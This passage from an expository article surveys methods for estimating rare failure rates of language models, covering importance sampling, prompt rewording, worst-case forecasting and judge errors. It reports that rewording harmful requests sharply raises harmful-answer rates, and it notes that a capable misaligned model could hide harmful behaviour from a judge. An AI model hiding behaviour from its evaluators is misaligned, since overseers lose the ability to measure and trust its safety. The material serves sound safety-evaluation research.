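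On Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues found average errors of 14% to 26% on three kinds of harmful request, compared with 31% to 129% for altered activations. These failures were not very rare, occurring in 0.25% to 3.8% of answers, and each comparison used only five repeats.

### Learning which questions fail

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* varies the prompt, which is closer to DeepMind's choice of initial conditions. The researchers filled in the blanks of school maths problems with different names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions of each. They used the cross-entropy method to learn which values to draw more often. A model failed a question if its most common answer out of several was wrong.

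Failures often clustered around a single value. In one problem, 81% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when an area was 35, partly because the model repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43. With 16 answers per question, the method needed 156 times fewer questions than plain sampling to reach the same precision, but with four answers per question on the same problem, it needed almost as many as plain sampling. A majority vote removes occasional slips and leaves the questions that a model consistently gets wrong, which are easier to target. However, someone who asks a question only once can still encounter those slips.

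The 156-fold saving is an outlier. No other combination of model and problem gave a saving of more than about 17-fold, and many gave between one- and fivefold. On a problem that Gemini got wrong 2.6% of the time, the failures were spread widely and the saving was close to zero. These figures count the questions used for learning, but each is for the best combination of learning and test sizes, which a tester would have to choose in advance.

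This method changes only the questions, so it doesn't need token probabilities, and a tester can use it on a model available only through a company's servers. Methods that use altered copies need the model's weights or its full token probabilities.

### From one prompt to many

A model's failure rate on one prompt, even when measured precisely, is a poor guide to its failure rate in use. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, and found that rewording could change the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They checked this by sampling 100 answers per request in the ordinary way. In a subset of 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 11% produced at least one harmful answer with the original wording, and 61% did with the wording that had the highest estimate.

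They then predicted the risk from requests the model had not yet received. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. If 1% of requests exceed τ, 100 new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions worked well when the team estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests and tested the predictions on the rest. But this was an easy test, because random splitting puts different wordings of the same request in both sets. The formula also gives new requests no chance of exceeding τ if none of the tested requests did.

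Extrapolating beyond the tested prompts can also underestimate the risk. Schwarzer and Niekum tried to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a larger set of real user messages marked as toxic. They measured danger by the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

They prefer forecasting to importance sampling partly because importance sampling involves deliberately causing many failures, which can be dangerous. The danger is greater when an altered agent can run commands than when it only produces text that nobody acts on, where the danger is small.

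### Do related models fail alike?

Altered copies and weaker agents are useful only if they fail in the same ways as the model under test. The coding results show that a model can write different faulty programs after only a short fine-tune. Separate models can differ even more. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got every version of one maths problem right by majority vote over 16 answers. Under the same rule, gpt-oss-20b failed often enough on that problem for the researchers to estimate its failure rate with a relative standard error of about 1%.

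Qwen's majority votes included no failures on that problem, so a failure predictor trained on them could not have helped a tester choose which versions of the problem to try on gpt-oss-20b. The two models come from different developers, so this is weaker evidence about versions of a single model.

Training can also make a failure more common. Earlier checkpoints then fail less often than the finished model, so they can't serve as weaker agents. A tester could in principle make a model that fails more often by exaggerating the changes between an earlier and a later checkpoint. Reichherzer and colleagues did this with models they had deliberately fine-tuned to fail, but they knew which failure to look for and had a program that detected it.

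### Errors by the judge

Every estimate in these studies is the rate at which a judge reports failure, which may differ from the true failure rate. If the judge wrongly flags a share a of safe outputs and misses a share b of failures, the measured rate is

p(1−b) + (1−p)a

If the true failure rate p is 1 in 10,000 and the judge's false-alarm rate a is 1 in 1,000, the measured rate is about 11 times too high even if the judge catches every failure. Neither more samples nor importance weights fix this. False alarms can also make importance sampling and plain sampling disagree. An altered copy may write fewer ordinary answers, so a small importance sample may miss the false alarms on those answers that a large plain sample includes.

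The harmful-request results are sensitive to such errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were safe. The same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms could explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B only if the judge makes many more mistakes on that model's answers. Angell and colleagues list judge error among their method's limitations, and note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could hide harmful behaviour from a judge.

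Outputs sampled for one definition of failure can give poor estimates for another. When Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, the reference rate for one prompt rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. They then reused the outputs that each method had generated for the stricter definition. Altered activations gave an estimate 58% too low, because this sampling favored the most toxic stories and seldom produced milder ones. The ensemble method's estimates were within about 14% of the reference rate. A tester who expects the definition of failure to change should include a substantial share of ordinary outputs in the sample or plan to sample again.

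### How far the tests reach

Researchers have checked these methods mostly on small models and short outputs, because checking them takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues note that measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by plain sampling takes about 100 billion outputs. Their precise reference values come from models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and outputs of 50 tokens or fewer. For events of similar rarity in ten-token outputs, estimation took about four times as many samples from the altered copy of Gemma-2 as from the altered copy of GPT-2 Small.

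An agent that works for hours may write many thousands of tokens, and the importance weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the weights to long reasoning and to conversations with several turns, but they did not test either extension. A conversation also requires a model of how users reply, and an error in that model would change the natural distribution.
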